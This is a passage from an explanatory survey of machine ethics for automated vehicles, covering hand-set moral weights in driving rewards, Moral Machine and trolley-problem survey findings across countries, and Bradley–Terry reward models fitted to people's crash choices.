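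| Egalitarian | Accelerate and steer hard | 0.43 | 0.82 | 4.91 | 4.60 | 4.5 m/s |

The utilitarian result is better for every road user than the contractarian one. It is also more equal by the contractarian policy's own measure, with a standard deviation of 1.56 against 1.83. This is probably because each policy's figures include the crashes that its own choices would cause a moment later. Under the contractarian policy, the figures for the same braking manoeuvre included a predicted collision with the oncoming car. A formula that seems to follow Rawls for a single choice can therefore give bad results when a program applies it move by move. De Moura and colleagues acknowledge that the egalitarian formula did worst in this scene, and they do not recommend any of the three.

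Some of the program's moral assumptions are in details a reader might skip. It sets the vulnerability constant to 1 for everyone, because fatality statistics did not separate pedestrians from car occupants at such low speeds. If pedestrians had been treated as 2.4 times as vulnerable and nothing else had changed, braking into the oncoming car would have scored better than the manoeuvre chosen under the utilitarian policy. The program also counts a vehicle as one road user however many people are inside. The plan is to add strict rules, because other considerations can always outweigh a harm score, and some actions may be unjustifiable even when they minimise harm.

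### Ethical Valence Theory

The same research group also developed the Ethical Valence Theory, which replaces weights with a ranking and a threshold. Evans and colleagues assume that every road user has a *claim* on the car that grows with how badly a collision would hurt them. Each also has a *valence*, a rank for how acceptable society finds it to protect that person. A *moral profile* determines how the car combines the two.

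In their example, children on foot rank highest, followed by elderly pedestrians, child passengers, elderly passengers, adult pedestrians and adult passengers. They base this order on survey findings that people in western societies prefer to spare the young and the vulnerable, but note that a German ethics commission rejects distinctions by age. The thresholds for severe harm, taken from accident research, are a velocity change of 6.94 m/s for a pedestrian and 7.78 m/s for the occupants in a frontal crash. These values generally correspond to about a 10% risk of serious injury.

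Under the profile they call *risk-averse altruism*, the car protects the highest-ranked road user as long as its own passengers do not face severe harm. Under *threshold egoism*, it protects its passengers as long as nobody with a higher rank faces severe harm. They try both on a car carrying a child and two adults, which can hit an oncoming car, a child on foot or a wall:

| Speed of the car | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
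|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | Hits the child | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) | Hits the wall | Hits the child |

At 54 km/h, the higher speed, hitting the wall would put the passengers at severe risk, so the altruist car protects them and runs over the child, which might surprise someone who chose that setting for its name. The egoist car gives way to the child because she faces severe harm. At the lower speed, neither threshold applies to the wall or the child, and the results are reversed.

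The threshold also causes a jump that a weighted sum would not. Around an impact speed of 28 km/h, a difference of 1 km/h can make the altruist car hit the child instead of the wall. The ranking also does not add up the claims of different people. For example, the oncoming car, with a child and an elderly person, outranks the car with a child and two adults, although it has fewer people in it. Evans and colleagues deliberately avoid summing claims across people so that many small harms cannot outweigh one person's large harm.

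Age can enter this system in two ways. Elderly people are more likely to suffer serious injury, which strengthens their claim, but some societies may be more willing to sacrifice them, which lowers their valence. Evans and colleagues therefore want designers to be clear about whether a fact about someone is supposed to affect their claim or their valence. They present the scheme as a "what if" study to help legislators and regulators, and do not recommend these settings.

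### Pricing risk in ordinary traffic

*Learning to Drive Ethically* applies the weights to everyday driving rather than rare dilemmas. Its agent chooses a target speed and lane position, and conventional controllers carry them out. For each nearby road user, the program multiplies the probability of a collision by the estimated harm, which depends on the change in velocity. The lighter party undergoes most of that change, about 95% for an 80 kg pedestrian hit by a 1,500 kg car. This raises the estimated harm to pedestrians, which gives them some extra protection even without a moral weight.

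The program turns these estimates into an ethical cost with three parts: the average risk to everyone, the average gap between people's risks, and the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The designers give each part a weight of 3.33, without arguing for it. Because the parts have very different sizes, equal weights don't give them equal influence. Suppose a pedestrian faces a 1% chance of a harm of 0.5, and the car's passenger faces almost no risk. The average risk is 0.0025, the gap is 0.005 and the worst harm is 0.5 (leaving out an optional exponent), so the worst-case part makes up more than 98% of the cost. Designers who combine rival moral theories face the same problem of scale.

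The agent then maximises its ordinary driving reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit. The training algorithm does this by adjusting a multiplier λ in the expression

J − λ · (D − η)

where J is the expected driving reward, D the expected total ethical cost and η the limit. The algorithm raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. It therefore finds the exchange rate between driving and risk by itself, and the designers choose the limit instead. They tried 0.6, 0.75 and 1.0. None of these numbers has an obvious meaning for a cyclist on the road.

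The agent trained on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo and was tested on 75 others. The average risk to other road users was 0.398 for an agent with no ethical cost and 0.071 for the full agent with a limit of 0.6. The risk to the agent's own car also fell, from 0.082 to 0.029. A "selfish" version that counted only its own risk still reduced the risk to others to 0.099, presumably because most ways of avoiding a crash protect both sides.

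The large drop from 0.398 is convincing within the simulation. The smaller differences are much less convincing, because results varied widely between scenes, and with a limit of 1.0 the selfish agent had the lower risk to itself. The experiment also compared the limit with an ordinary penalty, which left others with a risk of 0.158. This is weak evidence that limits generally work better than penalties, since a penalty with a different weight might have done better.

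The ordinary driving reward has moral content of its own. The agent gains 25 points for arriving and loses 10 for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. The designers say they treat all road users equally, but these penalties make hitting a pedestrian 1.5 times as bad as hitting a car. Leaving the road carries the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian, so if the agent could avoid another car only by driving off the road, this part of the reward would favour hitting the car.

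The agent also earns up to 0.7 points per time step for keeping to the desired speed, so 22 steps at the full rate outweigh the penalty for hitting a pedestrian. At ten steps a second, that is just over two seconds of driving. A collision also ends the episode, so the agent loses everything it would have earned afterwards, and the separate ethical cost further discourages collisions. Even so, it seems unlikely that anyone, if asked directly, would defend weighing two seconds of driving against hitting a pedestrian in this way.

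Vakili and colleagues, at the Iran University of Science and Technology, put everything into a single reward instead:

R = λ₁ · R(injury) + λ₂ · R(passenger) + λ₃ · R(damage) + λ₄ · R(efficiency)

The injury term penalises collisions according to their speed and the vulnerability of whoever the car hits. The passenger term penalises harsh braking, acceleration and steering. The damage term covers damage to the vehicle, and the efficiency term gives a small reward for progress. The agent is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value Q of each action. It chooses among nine combinations of steering, braking and accelerating.

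Vakili and colleagues tested their agent in three scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator: a broken traffic light, a cyclist who swerves and a child who runs after a ball. The agent usually slowed down or combined braking with steering. When it could not avoid a collision at the broken light, it often hit another vehicle side-on instead of a pedestrian or cyclist. It also hit the child at lower speeds than an agent trained mainly to make progress. These outcomes are sensible, but Vakili and colleagues describe them in words, without collision counts or injury rates, so it is hard to tell how large the improvement was.

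They chose the four weights through "domain expertise and iterative experimentation", and made sure that collision penalties outweighed the reward for progress. The weights also involve other moral choices. For example, the ratio of λ₃ to λ₁ determines how much risk of injury the car will accept to avoid damage to itself. Their description of the reward gives all four weights only as symbols, so a reader cannot work out this ratio.

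### Do written weights hide a moral decision?

A serious objection to hand-written rewards is that a weight looks like any other setting in a program, so an engineer can change it without anyone noticing that the car now values a cyclist differently. The way designers choose their weights supports this objection. Vakili and colleagues and de Moura and colleagues both adjusted theirs until the car behaved acceptably in a few scenarios, a test that many different weights could pass. A car that values its passenger at twice a pedestrian and one that values them equally may drive identically. Both would swerve even in a crash like the one in the first example, where the choice changes only at a ratio of 2.5. Tuning therefore leaves the moral question open, and the car acts on whichever value the engineer happened to stop at.

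Defenders can rightly reply that people can inspect and dispute written weights. *Learning to Drive Ethically* published its reward values and code, so anyone can object to its larger penalty for leaving the road than for hitting a car. If a network simply imitated human drivers, critics would have no such number to dispute. Evans and colleagues go further by separating the ranking of people, the injury threshold and the moral profile, so a regulator could reject the ranking by age and keep the rest.

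But the reply only works if designers publish the weights and critics know which parts of the system to check. The most questionable choice in the ethics-shaping experiments was in the code that generated the human data, and the tenfold penalty for endangering others failed because the car looked only four moves ahead. Publishing the weights also doesn't settle who should choose them, which is one reason other researchers fit them to the public's choices.

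Even if designers published all the weights, critics could not tell from them how a trained agent behaves. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, the agent with the ethical cost as an ordinary penalty exposed others to almost the same risk as the selfish agent (0.158 against 0.164), although their reward functions express very different values. Designers should therefore publish examples of how the car behaves as well as the numbers used to train it. Few people could say whether 7.78 m/s is the right threshold for severe harm, but most would have an opinion about a car that hits a child at 54 km/h to protect its passengers.

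## What surveys of crash choices found across countries

Designers who don't want to choose moral weights themselves can ask the public. The largest attempt is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several other universities opened in June 2016 and later translated into nine other languages. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people. Other researchers have since fitted models to these decisions, so weaknesses in the survey can end up in the models.

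### How the website built its dilemmas

Every dilemma involves a self-driving car whose brakes have suddenly failed. One picture shows the outcome if the car stays on course and another shows the outcome if it swerves, with skulls marking the characters who would die. Users click the outcome they prefer. They can open a written description, but the site hides it by default to keep the task undemanding.

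There are 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, doctors, athletes, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each side of a dilemma has between one and five of them. Each session has 13 dilemmas. One is completely random, and the other 12 test six contrasts twice each: humans against pets, more characters against fewer, younger against older, fit against large, higher social status against lower, and women against men.

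For an age dilemma, the program draws up to five pairs of characters matched by sex, such as a boy and an elderly man, and puts the younger member of each pair on one side and the older on the other. For a dilemma about numbers, it puts identical groups on both sides and adds extra characters to one of them. "Younger" can therefore mean an adult facing an elderly person as well as a child facing an adult, and the extra character in a "more lives" dilemma can be a cat.

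The program then randomly varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether both groups are pedestrians or one is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This multiplies 1,421,927 basic combinations by 18, which gives about 26 million dilemmas. A conventional survey could test only a few of these contrasts together, because each one requires more respondents.

### How to read the main measure

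Awad and colleagues summarise each preference with a number called the average marginal component effect. It is the change in a group's chance of survival when one attribute changes, averaged over everything else that varies:

Δ = P(spared | younger) − P(spared | older)

The effect for age was 0.49, which is the share of age dilemmas in which respondents spared the younger group minus the share in which they spared the older group. Every age dilemma sets a younger group against an older one, so the two shares add up to 100%, and respondents must have spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time. The effect for staying on course was 0.06, which means respondents chose to stay on course about 53% of the time.

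Randomisation allows the researchers to attribute the 0.49 to age. Younger groups jaywalk, or sit in the car, as often as older ones, so those features cancel out. But the average doesn't show how much people differ. An effect of 0.5 could come from a population in which everyone spares the young three times out of four, or from one in which half the people always spare the young and the other half ignore age.

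The size of the effect also depends on which dilemmas the designers include. The site later added a few with the same kind of people on both sides, such as young against young, which Awad and colleagues left out of their main results. In such a dilemma, a young group's chance of survival is 50%, whatever the respondent thinks about age. If these dilemmas made up half the data, the 74.5% would fall to about 62%, the 25.5% for older groups would rise to about 38%, and the effect of age would halve. The effects of staying on course, protecting pedestrians and obeying the law would grow. The 0.49 therefore can't be used directly as a moral weight in a reward function.

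### Differences in strength, rarely in direction

Worldwide, the three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Among single characters, respondents most preferred to spare the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman, and they were more inclined to spare dogs than criminals.

Awad and colleagues then calculated all nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. The ranges in this table are rough because they come from the axis labels of a plot with one point per country.

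| Preference for sparing | Worldwide effect | Country averages | Do countries differ in direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Strong | 0.3 to 0.7 | No, only in strength |
| More lives over fewer | Strong | 0.4 to 0.6 | No, only in strength |
| Younger over older | 0.49 | 0.4 to 0.6 | No, only in strength |
| Legal over illegal crossing | Moderate | 0.25 to 0.45 | No, only in strength |
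| Higher over lower status | Weaker but clear | 0.2 to 0.5 | No, only in strength |
| Fit over large | Weaker but clear | 0.05 to 0.25 | No, only in strength |
| Women over men | Weaker but clear | 0 to 0.3 | Nearly all favour women |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Weak | 0 to 0.2 | Some countries have almost no preference |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 0 to 0.09 | Some countries have almost no preference |

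These differences are smaller than reports of a moral divide between East and West suggest. Respondents in a country that scores 0.4 on age spare the younger group 70% of the time, compared with 80% in a country that scores 0.6. On most contrasts, a majority vote would give the same answer in every country.

Differences in strength can still change the choice when two preferences conflict. Suppose a car must hit either a young jaywalker or an older person who is crossing legally. In one country the effect of age is 0.6 and the effect of legality is 0.25, while in another they are 0.4 and 0.45. These values are invented, but they lie within the observed ranges. If the two effects roughly add up, their relative size decides the outcome, as it does with hand-written weights. People in the first country would then favor sparing the young jaywalker and people in the second the older person, even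 though both groups prefer to spare the young and the law-abiding.

By a rough calculation, differences between countries account for little of the variation in single choices. In the most spread-out case that the range for age allows, half of all respondents live in countries that spare the younger group 70% of the time, and half in countries that do so 80% of the time. The variance between countries is then 0.05² = 0.0025. The total variance of a yes-or-no choice with an average of 75% is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so countries account for about 1.3% of it. If the true range were twice as wide, they would account for about 5%. The rest doesn't measure how much people in the same country disagree, because it also includes differences between dilemmas and inconsistency in people's answers.

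Personal characteristics had little effect on choices either. On the site, 492,921 users filled in a survey about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. All the effects were below 0.1. Men, for instance, were 0.06 less inclined than women to spare female characters, but men still favoured sparing them. No characteristic split respondents into groups with opposite preferences.

### Three clusters of countries

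To look for groups of similar countries, Awad and colleagues converted each effect to a standard score, which measures how far a country is from the average relative to the typical spread. A clustering program started with 130 separate countries and repeatedly merged the most similar groups, producing a tree with three main branches.

The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries, with a Scandinavian and Protestant subgroup and an English-speaking subgroup. It also includes Kenya and South Africa, according to Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save*. The Eastern cluster includes Japan and Taiwan, but also Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries, France, and some current and former French territories.

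The preference for sparing the young and people of higher status was much weaker in Eastern countries and much stronger in Southern countries. Southern countries also had a stronger preference than the other two clusters for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. All three clusters gave similar weight to sparing pedestrians over passengers and to sparing people who cross legally.

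Standard scores make these contrasts look bigger than they are on the original scale and give each of the nine preferences the same influence on the clusters. A difference of a few hundredths in the preference for staying on course can therefore count as much as a difference of 0.1 in the preference for humans over pets, though the smaller difference would affect a car's choices far less.

The clusters reflect cultural differences. Awad and colleagues divided the tree into nine clusters and compared them with the nine groups on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which sorts countries by their answers to surveys about values. About 59% of countries belonged to the most common cultural group in their cluster, far more than in random groupings. Language is unlikely to explain the match, since Spain falls with its European neighbours instead of with Latin America, and the same clusters appear among users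 who relied only on the pictures.

Readers cannot safely infer a country's values from its cluster. In the nine-cluster version, Brazil is grouped with Poland and Russia, Vietnam is grouped with the United Kingdom and the United States, and Kenya has a cluster to itself. The finding of three clusters also depends partly on the method. Awad and colleagues tested several clustering methods with two measures of fit, and for small numbers of clusters, a different method scored better on each measure than the one they used.

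### Individualism, institutions and inequality

Some of the variation between countries follows known cultural differences. Respondents in individualistic cultures, which emphasise the distinct value of each person, had a stronger preference for saving more lives. Those in collectivistic cultures, which emphasise respect for older people, had a weaker preference for saving the young.

Respondents in richer countries with a stronger rule of law were more willing to sacrifice jaywalkers. Awad and colleagues suggest that people in countries with weaker institutions see more rule-breaking and less punishment for it, and so tolerate it more. Respondents in countries with greater income inequality also treated characters of high and low status more unequally. The preference for sparing women was stronger in countries where women have better prospects of health and survival.

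The researchers also compared how far each country's preferences were from those of the United States with its cultural distance from the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey. The rank correlation was 0.49, so culture measured this way accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in the rankings. The four patterns above held when the researchers controlled for several other factors. But correlations between national averages do not show why people answered as they did, or even that individualists within a country have a stronger preference for saving more lives than other people there.

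Respondents in some countries may have paid more attention or recognised the characters more easily, which may explain part of the variation between countries but probably not most of it. Careless clicks pull every effect towards zero, and the effects were larger among users who had opened the written description. If attention were the main cause, countries with a strong preference for sparing the young should also have a strong preference for sparing humans over pets, but the correlation between those two preferences across the 130 countries is only 0.004. The preferences for sparing the young and for sparing more lives have a correlation of 0.65, which is consistent with attention having some effect.

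### Trolley problems in 42 and 45 countries

The Moral Machine website also offered three versions of the trolley problem without any cars. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed answers from 70,000 people, with at least 200 from each country. In every version, one death prevents five:

- Switch is Thomson's bystander case, with a man at the switch and one worker on the side track.
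- In Loop, he can also divert the trolley, but here the worker's body is what stops it before it reaches the five.
- In Footbridge, he can push a large man in front of the trolley to stop it.

Averaged over countries, 81% of respondents would sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. This order was the same in all 42 countries, though the size of the drop from Switch to Footbridge varied. A model that only counts deaths would miss this drop, which averaged 30 percentage points.

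Overall willingness to sacrifice someone varied much more. It was far higher in the United States than in China or Japan, but Awad and colleagues warn against treating this difference as typical of East and West. The United States was among the most willing of the Western countries, and China and Japan were among the least willing of the Eastern ones, so earlier studies that compared only these countries probably exaggerated the divide. The gap between responses to Loop and Footbridge also differed between countries, even among those with large samples, which suggests that culture influences how people feel about pushing someone.

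One proposed explanation is *relational mobility*, meaning how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Other research has found that people who endorse sacrifice seem less trustworthy, so endorsing it may be riskier where friends are hard to replace. Across 23 countries, relational mobility correlated with endorsing sacrifice at 0.67 in Switch and 0.64 in Footbridge. Within Asia the correlations were above 0.9, but the reported p-values imply that these figures come from only about six countries, so they are weak evidence.

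A second large project, a 2022 study by Bago and colleagues in 45 countries, produced a similar result. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, people in every country studied favoured the utilitarian choice more in the switch case than in the footbridge case. The review also describes a study in which Indigenous people from the remote Yalimo valley in Papua had a weaker preference for utilitarian judgments than Canadians did. A viral website is unlikely to reach such communities, so its figures may understate how much acceptance of utilitarian choices varies around the world.

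Smaller studies also fit the pattern. In *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* (Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser, 2016), a survey of 659 people, participants from Russia and three English-speaking countries all considered harmful actions worse than harmful omissions, and harm as a means worse than harm as a side effect. Awad and colleagues think the shared order reflects basic mental processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they offer no direct evidence for this. Norms against pushing people to their deaths could simply be very widespread.

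In a more recent survey, *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked nearly 11,000 people in eight countries about ordinary traffic. Respondents chose how far to one side of its lane an automated vehicle should drive, which shifts risk between road users. Their answers were strikingly similar across countries. The survey did not replicate the Moral Machine, because nobody had to choose between victims. The results suggest that countries may agree more about how cars should distribute risk in ordinary driving than about crash dilemmas, although eight countries are too few to be sure.

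### Who answered

Anyone could visit the Moral Machine, and the people who did were not typical of their countries. About 70% were male, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. In the trolley study, about a third of the respondents were young college-educated men.

Awad and colleagues reply that the results line up with known cultural groups and economic statistics, which would be surprising if the answers were mostly noise. They also checked the American data by dividing respondents into 300 combinations of age, sex, income and education and reweighting them to match the census. Twenty combinations had no respondents, but these made up less than 4% of the population. Reweighting made little difference to any preference except the one for sparing pedestrians, and the five strongest preferences stayed in the same order.

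This makes it unlikely that the American results are just the opinions of young men. But reweighting assumes that, say, a 60-year-old woman who plays an online game about car crashes thinks like one who doesn't. The researchers also did not repeat the check for the other 129 countries, and visitors to the site may be much less typical of the population in a country where few people use the internet. If young, educated internet users resemble each other across borders, the survey would underestimate the differences between countries.

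Small samples have the opposite effect. The smallest country in the analysis had 101 respondents. If each of them completed one session, they judged about 202 age dilemmas between them. With 75% of choices favouring the young, the standard error of the age effect would be:

2 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 202) ≈ 0.06

The 95% margin of error would then be about ±0.12, wider than the whole range of country averages for age. The largest country had 448,125 respondents, so its figure is very precise, but some countries may rank at the extremes by chance.

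The worldwide averages depend on how many people visited from each country, and a disproportionate number came from the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France. Giving every country the same weight would make Luxembourg count as much as India, while weighting by population would let China and India dominate. The researchers describe all three weightings as justifiable but open to criticism. Any "global preference" therefore depends partly on a decision about whose opinions count, as does any single model trained on the pooled data.

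### When respondents can choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine requires people to choose who dies, so they cannot answer that a car should ignore age. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how much this matters with 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. One group had to decide, for instance, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other group could also choose to treat both equally.

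In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women, while 97.9% of the second group chose to treat men and women equally. About 80% chose equal treatment of children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer except when the choice concerned the number of lives. In a further study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as how many people are at risk, to one that also considers personal features such as age and status.

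The designers of the Moral Machine replied in the same journal. They pointed out that the first two options mention killing and the third doesn't, which makes the third more attractive. It could be worded just as accurately as the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this problem. In another study with 843 Americans, they worded the third option as the car deciding who to save and who to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Even so, 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted them to ignore status. Jaywalking was the only question on which a majority, a narrow 53.1%, favored people who obey the law over equal treatment.

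The reply also drew on unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After a session, users could state their preferences on nine sliders, each with a midpoint that meant no preference. Answers from 585,531 users confirmed strong preferences for sparing humans, more lives, the young and people who cross legally. The most common position for gender and fitness was the midpoint. The sliders and the dilemmas clearly conflicted only on social status, where people had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but put the slider in the middle when asked directly.

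The slider data are good evidence that the preference for the young doesn't come only from the website forcing people to choose. They are weaker evidence than the sample size suggests, though, because each slider started at a position estimated from the user's own choices in the dilemmas, which could have nudged users towards confirming those choices. The pattern was the same among people who had moved a given slider, but they could still have left it close to where it started.

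The two methods may measure different things. Suppose 80% of people were indifferent to age and picked at random, while the other 20% always spared the young. The age effect would be 0.2, far below the observed 0.49. So many people who would choose equal treatment as a policy probably still lean towards the young when they have to pick one person. Someone can feel that a child's death is worse and still not want a manufacturer to program cars to act on that feeling.

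In the forced condition of Bigman and Gray's experiment, nearly 88% chose to spare women over men, whereas the country averages in the Moral Machine correspond to sparing women only about 50% to 65% of the time. A direct question about gender measures how many people lean one way, even slightly. In the Moral Machine, legality and the car's path also vary and can easily override a slight preference. A programmer who read 88% as a strong moral preference would therefore give gender far too much weight.

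Bigman and Gray tested only two Western countries, so their experiments cannot show whether the wish for equal treatment varies between cultures. This gap is serious because two countries could rank victims differently when forced to choose and still agree that a car shouldn't rank them at all.

### Screens, headsets and points of view

People clicking on cartoons at home may choose differently than they would while driving. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, compared text with realistic three-dimensional scenes, viewed either on a desktop screen or through a virtual-reality headset. Their first experiment had 85 participants, mostly from a German university. Those with headsets had about four seconds to decide, while those at a desktop had unlimited time. In a second experiment, 93 people in headsets sometimes had as little as 1.2 seconds.

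Participants' choices hardly changed across conditions. They saved children about 90% of the time, women and girls about 60%, and elderly people about 10%. Other researchers had found large differences between virtual reality and text in classic moral dilemmas. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that traffic dilemmas may be different because they usually involve comparing victims rather than choosing between a moral rule and a better outcome.

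The one exception was age. In the second experiment, participants valued elderly people more in the realistic scenes than in the text, and the shift was large compared with the overall penalty for being old. A label such as "elderly" may draw more attention to age than a figure on the road does. The first experiment was inconclusive about this shift. If it is real, text surveys exaggerate how willing people are to sacrifice the old. Age is also one of the contrasts on which countries differ most clearly.

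The German students in the experiments were a fairly uniform group. They largely agreed on how much gender mattered but varied considerably in how much weight they gave to age. Even so, the typical preference for the young was more than twice the standard deviation between people, so nearly everyone favored the young. The students therefore seem to differ from each other as countries do, more in the strength of their preferences than in the direction.

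Choices also depend on the respondent's place in the scene. The Moral Machine shows every crash from above, as an outsider would see it. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, asked Americans to choose whether to sacrifice one passenger or one pedestrian while imagining themselves as the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer. Respondents sacrificed the pedestrian in 22.8% of cases when they imagined being the pedestrian, 32.4% when they imagined being the passenger and 30.7% as observers. Self-interest shifted their choices, but most people in every role still sacrificed the passenger.

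Time limits had a larger effect. People given five seconds to answer sacrificed the pedestrian in 21.5% of cases, compared with 36.5% for those given 30 seconds. Frank and colleagues excluded about a quarter of the participants for answering too slowly in the short condition or too quickly in the long one. Those people may have had different views, which makes the result less certain, but the effect also appeared in three further studies. Whether the car was heading for the pedestrian or the barrier made little difference, which fits the weak preference for staying on course in the Moral Machine.

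These shifts are large compared with the differences between countries. The Moral Machine's country averages for the choice between passengers and pedestrians run from about 0 to 0.2, which means that about 50% to 60% of choices spare the pedestrians. Imagining oneself as the pedestrian instead of the passenger changed the answers by about as much as that whole range. If respondents in every country react to the framing in the same way, comparisons between countries remain valid, but the absolute numbers still depend on the perspective the survey gives respondents. A model fitted to those numbers would learn an outsider's view of the crash, although the people who buy the cars will mostly be passengers.

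## Rewards learned from people's choices

A survey produces choices, but a reinforcement-learning agent needs a score for every outcome. Researchers get these scores from a reward model, a reward function that they fit to preference data (records of which of two outcomes people chose) instead of writing by hand. Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

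### From percentages to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each outcome a positive strength and assumes that people choose between two outcomes in proportion to their strengths. If outcome A has strength 3 and outcome B has strength 1, people choose A three times out of four. Rewards have to add up, so modellers use the logarithm of the strength as the score r. The probability that someone chooses A is then

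P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Dividing this by the probability of choosing B leaves e^(r(A) − r(B)), and taking the logarithm gives the gap between the scores:

r(A) − r(B) = ln( P / (1 − P) )

If three out of four people prefer that a car hit a barrier rather than a pedestrian, the odds are 3 to 1 and the difference in reward between the two outcomes is ln 3, or about 1.10.

| Share choosing A | Odds | Score gap |
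|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 53% | 1.13 to 1 | 0.12 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

Researchers can check the formula's predictions. If 75% of people prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the two score gaps add up to 2.20, so 90% should prefer A to C. Real choices may not fit this pattern. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no set of scores reproduces people's choices, the best-fitting scores depend on which pairs the researchers asked about. Suppose that only 75% prefer A to C. Researchers who ask only about A–B and B–C will place A 2.20 above C, while those who ask about all three pairs equally often will place it about 1.51 above. The car would therefore learn a different reward from the same people, even if they answered honestly in both cases.

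Preference data determine only the difference between the two options' scores. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the formula's result, so choices within a dilemma don't show how bad the dilemma is as a whole. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device".

A reward model might score two fatal outcomes at 6.1 and 5.0, or at −5.0 and −6.1, and fit people's choices equally well, because only the difference between the scores affects the fit. This is harmless when the agent makes one choice and stops, but it could be dangerous in a sequential model. If uneventful driving scores 0, an agent with the first pair of scores gains by crashing. To prevent this, designers have to include comparisons between crashes and safe journeys, or set the zero point themselves.

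### Fitting a reward model

To fit the scores, a program starts with arbitrary values and uses the formula to calculate the probability of each recorded choice. It then adjusts the scores to minimise the loss, which is the sum of −ln(probability) over all the choices.

Suppose 75 of 100 people chose A, and the program starts with a gap of 0. The formula then gives each option a probability of 0.5. Each choice of A pulls the gap up by 0.5 and each choice of B pulls it down by 0.5, so the gap grows. When the gap reaches 1.10, the formula gives A a probability of 0.75. The 75 choices of A now pull up by 0.25 each and the 25 choices of B pull down by 0.75 each, so the pulls cancel. The average loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.56, the lowest value any gap can give.

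Few crash dilemmas come up often enough for designers to score each outcome separately. Designers usually calculate the score from features instead, such as the number of children or whether someone is jaywalking, and fit a weight for each feature. Fitting the weights then amounts to logistic regression on the differences in features between the two outcomes. The fitted weights work like hand-written moral weights, except that they come from people's choices.

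This approach solves one problem with the Moral Machine's main measure, which shrinks the effect of age when a survey includes dilemmas between two young groups. In a logistic regression, such dilemmas have an age difference of zero, so they have no direct effect on the weight for age.

Careless answers still make the estimated gap too small. If one person in five clicks at random, a true preference of 75% shows up as 70% and the gap falls from 1.10 to 0.85. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) describes Bradley–Terry reward models as sensitive to noisy data and limited in how well they generalise to new situations. Very small groups of respondents can make the gap too large. If two people judge a pair and both choose A, the best-fitting gap is infinite, and the program will keep widening it unless other data or a limit on training stops it.

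*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the basic model does not allow ties and reduces every consideration to a single number. The lack of ties matters in crash dilemmas because most of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose equal treatment when they had the option. Without that option, a respondent who favors equal treatment has to pick a victim, and the program counts the answer as a preference.

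### What the agent does with the scores

In 1,000 identical crashes, an agent that maximises the score will hit the barrier every time, whereas people would have chosen it about 750 times. A 53% preference, such as the one for staying on course in the Moral Machine, would also decide every case. The agent could instead choose at random in proportion to the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which would reproduce the split of 750 to 250, but few people would want a car to decide this way when it could do what most of them prefer.

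Choosing the more popular option is defensible, since a majority vote does the same. But a slim majority may result only from how the survey posed the question, and a policy that maximises the score still makes every car in the fleet choose that option.

For a choice between known outcomes, only the order of the scores matters. Sun and Shen (2024) defend the model on this basis in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, arguing that a reward model only needs to preserve the correct ranking. They study language models, where a program typically picks the best of several answers. A car also has to weigh probabilities, so the sizes of the gaps between scores matter. Suppose three outcomes score 0, 1.10 and 2.20. A manoeuvre that is certain to produce the middle outcome is exactly as good as one with an even chance of the best or the worst. If the best outcome scored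 3 instead, the ranking would be the same, but the car would take the gamble.

Bradley–Terry gaps are a poor scale for weighing risks because they measure how far people agree, and people can agree overwhelmingly about something trivial. Perhaps 99% would prefer that a pedestrian walks away unhurt rather than with a bruise, which gives a gap of 4.60. If 75% would spare a child over an adult, the gap is 1.10. An agent that multiplies these scores by probabilities would accept a sizeable risk of hitting the child instead of the adult to avoid a bruise. A designer who wants a car to trade off risks therefore needs survey questions about risks, because choices between outcomes that are certain don't show how much risk of one harm people would accept to avoid another.

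### What a neural network found in the Moral Machine data

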